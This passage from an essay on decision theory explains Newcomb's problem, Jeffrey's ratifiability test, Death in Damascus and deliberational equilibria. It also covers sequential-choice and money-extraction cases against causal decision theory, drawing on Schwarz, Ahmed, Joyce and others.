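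If Levi insists that declining to adopt was never an option for her, he has to accept that a trusted friend can remove a person's options just by predicting her correctly. It seems more natural to call something an option if it depends on what she decides, even when everyone knows what she will decide.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before she chooses.

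Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so she should take only the opaque box. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) defends causal decision theory (CDT), which tells her to choose the act that does most to bring about good results, even if it is also a sign of bad results that it doesn't cause. Under CDT, she should take both boxes, because this adds $1,000 to whatever is in the opaque one.

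Levi denies that this is a proper decision problem. The predictor's record shows how often people do what the predictor expected, but the player needs the probability that the predictor expected her to take one box, given that she does. To work that out from the record, she has to know how likely each prediction was beforehand, and this would fix the probability of her own choice. Most philosophers who write about the problem accept probabilities for one's own choices, and the rest of this debate depends on them.

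### Choosing what still looks best once chosen

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the best-known version of evidential decision theory, came to think that it gave the wrong answer in cases like this. Skyrms (1990) explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to deal with them. An act is ratifiable if it is still the best one when we suppose that the agent has chosen it.

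To test an option, the player supposes that she has decided on it, works out what she would then believe, and checks whether another act looks better given those beliefs. Taking only the opaque box fails the test, because if she had decided on it, she would believe that the box held $1 million and that taking both boxes would get her $1,000 more. Taking both boxes passes, because she would then believe that the opaque box was empty and that taking it alone would get her nothing instead of $1,000.

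The test depends on a forecast of what she is about to do. But she can't choose a convenient forecast, as the spender did with her budget, because she has to test each option using the forecast that she will choose it.

### A bet on the predictor

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, discusses a two-stage version, "Newcomb Insurance With A Coin", which he adapted from an example by Arif Ahmed. The transparent box is now empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take one box. She can take one box, take both, or toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor always foresees which option she will choose, but not how the coin will land. If she tosses it, the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

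Before she sees what is in the box, she must bet on whether the predictor foresaw how many boxes she took. If she bets that the predictor was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that the predictor was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

Suppose first that she can choose both steps at once and bind herself to them. The table gives her total in dollars for each plan, averaged over the coin toss if the plan includes one. The last two columns apply Jeffrey's test by showing how much she would expect to get if she had settled on the plan, and how much she would then expect from the best other plan.

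| Plan | Box full | Box empty | Expected if she settles on it | Best other plan then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | 125 | −75 | 125 | 175 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 | 75 | 175 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 | −25 | 75 |
| Toss, bet "right" | 75 | −25 | 25 | 75 |
| Toss, bet "wrong" | 125 | 25 | 75 | 75 |

Only the last plan passes, because once she has settled on it, no other plan looks better than $75. So a player who follows CDT and can bind her bet will toss the coin, bet against the predictor and expect $75.

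Suppose that she chooses one step at a time. After taking either one box or both, she will be sure that the predictor foresaw her choice, so she will bet "right". After a toss, she will think the predictor had an even chance of being right, so she will bet "wrong", which is worth 25 on average.

If she has decided to take one box, she expects the box to be full and her total to be $125. She would expect less from taking both boxes instead, because she would then bet "right" and finish with $100 − $75 = $25. She would expect the same total from tossing the coin, $100 + $25 = $125. So taking one box passes the test. The other two first steps also pass, but she expects only $75 if she has decided to toss and only $25 if she has decided to take both. Schwarz favours a version of CDT that requires the best of the options that pass, so she takes one box and finishes with $125.

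She therefore gains $50 by being unable to bind herself, whereas in the film example a friend who kept the coupon could get the filmgoer the best film. In the side-bet problem, a player who controls both steps can't settle on one box because she could take both and bet against the predictor, which looks worth $175 when the box is full. She can't count on that combination if she chooses step by step. If she takes both boxes, she will believe by the time she bets that the predictor foresaw it, so betting against the predictor will look like a mistake. Her forecast of her own bet makes it sensible to take one box, and the predictor foresees this and fills it.

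Schwarz points out that binding would not hurt her if the contents of the box stayed the same. With a full box, tossing and betting "wrong" is worth 125 on average, as much as she gets by choosing in steps. With an empty box, it is worth 25, while taking one box and betting "right" would lose 75. Control over both steps therefore gets her at least as much from either box, but it also makes the box more likely to be empty. An evidential decision theorist avoids this problem because taking one box and betting "right" is the best news whether she chooses the steps together or separately.

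The result also depends on a debatable assumption about what the player would believe if she changed her mind. Discussing a similar case in *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz suggests that someone who is sure of a prediction and then acts against it might conclude that the predictor was mistaken. If the player would think this after taking both boxes, she would bet "wrong" and win. Taking both would then look worth 175, and she couldn't settle on one box even when choosing in steps.

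### Death in Damascus

Sometimes every option fails Jeffrey's test. In a well-known example, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and going to Aleppo. Death has predicted where he will be and is waiting there. Suppose surviving is worth 100 and dying is worth 0. If the man decides on Aleppo, he believes that Death is in Aleppo, so Damascus looks worth 100. The reverse happens if he decides on Damascus, so whichever city he chooses, he will wish he had chosen the other. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that deliberation can change course in this way even when the only new information comes from the deliberation itself.

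Brian Skyrms suggested treating deliberation as a gradual process. Each time the man leans towards a city, he becomes more confident that he will go there, and so more confident that Death is there. He then recalculates the value of going to each city and adjusts how far he leans.

Suppose the journey to Aleppo costs him 20, and let p be the probability he gives to going there. If he trusts Death's prediction completely, p is also his probability that Death is in Aleppo. The two cities are then worth

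Aleppo: 100(1 − p) − 20

Damascus: 100p.

They are equal when p is 40%. The table shows how he could get from 80% to 40% if, at each step, he moved his probability by one percentage point for every 4 points of difference between the cities.

| Step | Probability of going to Aleppo | Aleppo looks worth | Damascus looks worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 60% | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 50% | 30 | 50 |
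| 4 | 45% | 35 | 45 |
| 5 | 42.5% | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| Limit | 40% | 40 | 40 |

At 40% he has no reason to lean further toward either choice. Philosophers call this an equilibrium, and deliberational theories tell people to deliberate until they reach one. Anyone who accepts this account has to reject Levi's stronger claim, because the account requires the man to assign a probability to his own choice at every step.

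Deliberational theorists disagree about what he should do next. Joyce thinks he may pick either city, because at 40% both look equally good, even though he knows he will regret his choice as soon as he makes it. Frank Arntzenius thinks that a rational person shouldn't expect to regret a choice. On his view, rational deliberation ends in the balanced state, not in a decision for either city.

### Undecided, with somewhere to go

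Some critics object that the man has to be somewhere tomorrow, and a 40% inclination towards Aleppo doesn't determine where. Schwarz replies that indecision is the right attitude in such cases. Something will eventually settle where he goes, perhaps a process in his brain that he doesn't control, but he won't have chosen that destination for a reason.

Ahmed raised a more serious objection in 2014, which Schwarz's *Dicing with death* discusses. For a small fee, the man can let a coin decide, and Death can't predict how it will land. The coin would cut his chance of dying from nearly 1 to 1/2. Suppose the journey is free and the fee is 1. When he is completely undecided, each city looks worth 50 and the coin looks worth 49 after the fee, so he refuses to pay for it. If Death can foresee where an undecided man will end up, refusing is a bad mistake.

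A defender could say that the objection depends on what Death can foresee. If Death can foresee only decisions, and not how indecision ends, the undecided man has an even chance of escaping, and buying the coin is a waste of money. If Death can foresee both, the man's estimate of 50 for each city is too high, because Death will be waiting in whichever city he goes to. A rule that allows him to rely on that estimate then also allows him to refuse the coin, which is the only precaution that would help.

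### A forecast that traps the chooser

An option can also pass Jeffrey's test only because the agent expects herself to do something bad. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* examines another of Ahmed's examples, in which a woman can choose whether to press a button. Pressing costs her $1 if a reliable predictor expected her to press, and pays her $1 if not. Afterwards she can bet that the predictor was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. Because she trusts the predictor, she will take the bet.

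If she is sure that she will press, she expects to lose $1 and win $0.50. Not pressing would make the prediction false and seems likely to cost her $1.50 on the bet, so she presses and loses $0.50 for certain. If she is sure that she won't press, she expects to win $0.50, while pressing would give her $1 − $1.50 = −$0.50. Both choices appear stable. She could also remain undecided, which is worth $0.

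The first choice is a version of the gloomy kind of self-licensing. She presses because she believes she will, which makes the belief true. A theory that accepts any equilibrium seems to allow this. Schwarz's version doesn't, because it requires the best equilibrium, in which she doesn't press. If she starts out thinking she is 70% likely to press, she should notice that not pressing is better and revise that estimate instead of acting on it.

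But requiring the best equilibrium can also lead a person to drop her plan halfway. Schwarz imagines a player who is offered two buttons, one after the other. If the predictor expected her to press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If the predictor expected anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. At the start, pressing only the first button fails the test, because pressing neither would look better, at $15 against $12. The only plan that passes is to press both, for $10. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither. Stopping there now passes and is worth $12, so she stops. She gets $2 more than she planned, but her plan was a wrong forecast of what she would do.

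A decision problem may also have no equilibrium. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz admits that in some problems no act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable, and that he isn't sure what to say about them.

Rejecting theories whose advice changes during deliberation also has a drawback. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that no plausible stable theory can satisfy the sure thing principle. Under this principle, roughly, someone who would prefer one act to another whether or not some event happens should also prefer it when they don't know whether the event will happen. Many people find this principle as hard to give up as stability.

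### Paying to avoid one's own purchase

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who exploits the difference between what a buyer believes while choosing and what her choice reveals. In Schwarz's account of the case, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, the buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy nothing. A reliable predictor has put $3 in each box it did not expect her to buy.

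The predictor can't have expected her to buy both boxes. So while she is choosing, she must think at least one box has no more than a 50% chance of being the one the predictor expected her to buy. That box looks worth at least $1.50, and under orthodox CDT she should buy it. But if the predictor is right nine times out of ten, the box she buys contains $3 only one time in ten, so on average it is worth $0.30 and she loses $0.70.

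Jeffrey's test doesn't help her, because none of her three options passes it. If she had decided on either box, the other would look full, and if she had decided to buy nothing, both would.

Now suppose she can pay $0.20 beforehand to avoid the offer. She foresees that she would buy a box and probably lose money, so she pays. She could have kept her $0.20 and bought nothing. Like the sophisticated filmgoer who settles for the worst film, she loses out by acting on a correct forecast of her own choice, although she has no present bias.

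In a comment on Schwarz's post about dynamic consistency, a reader named Dmitri describes an exchange with a larger loss. A player picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the circle. The predictor has forecast which box she will end up with and left it empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill charging her $100 in the remaining one. If she picks A and gives probability x to keeping it, the expected value in dollars is 100x − 100 for keeping and 100x − 60 for swapping. Swapping looks $40 better whatever she forecasts, so she pays $60 and gets an empty box. If she had been the sort of person who keeps her first box, it would also have been empty, but she would still have her $60.

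Schwarz replies that no first choice is stable here, so the agent should, if she can, decide by tossing something such as a coin. If the predictor can't foresee the result, each prediction is equally likely and she has no reason to swap. But if the predictor can foresee it, Schwarz thinks she has to swap, and calls the case worrying.

Such losses don't automatically favour evidential decision theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a case with several stages in which evidential decision theorists predictably do worse than causal ones, and argues that someone could invent a case against almost any theory. Losing to one imaginary predictor is therefore weak evidence about how a person should choose in general. It is more useful to ask whether she loses because her forecast is wrong, as the man who refuses Death's coin may, or because she can't act on a better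 plan even though her forecast is correct, like the buyer who pays $0.20.
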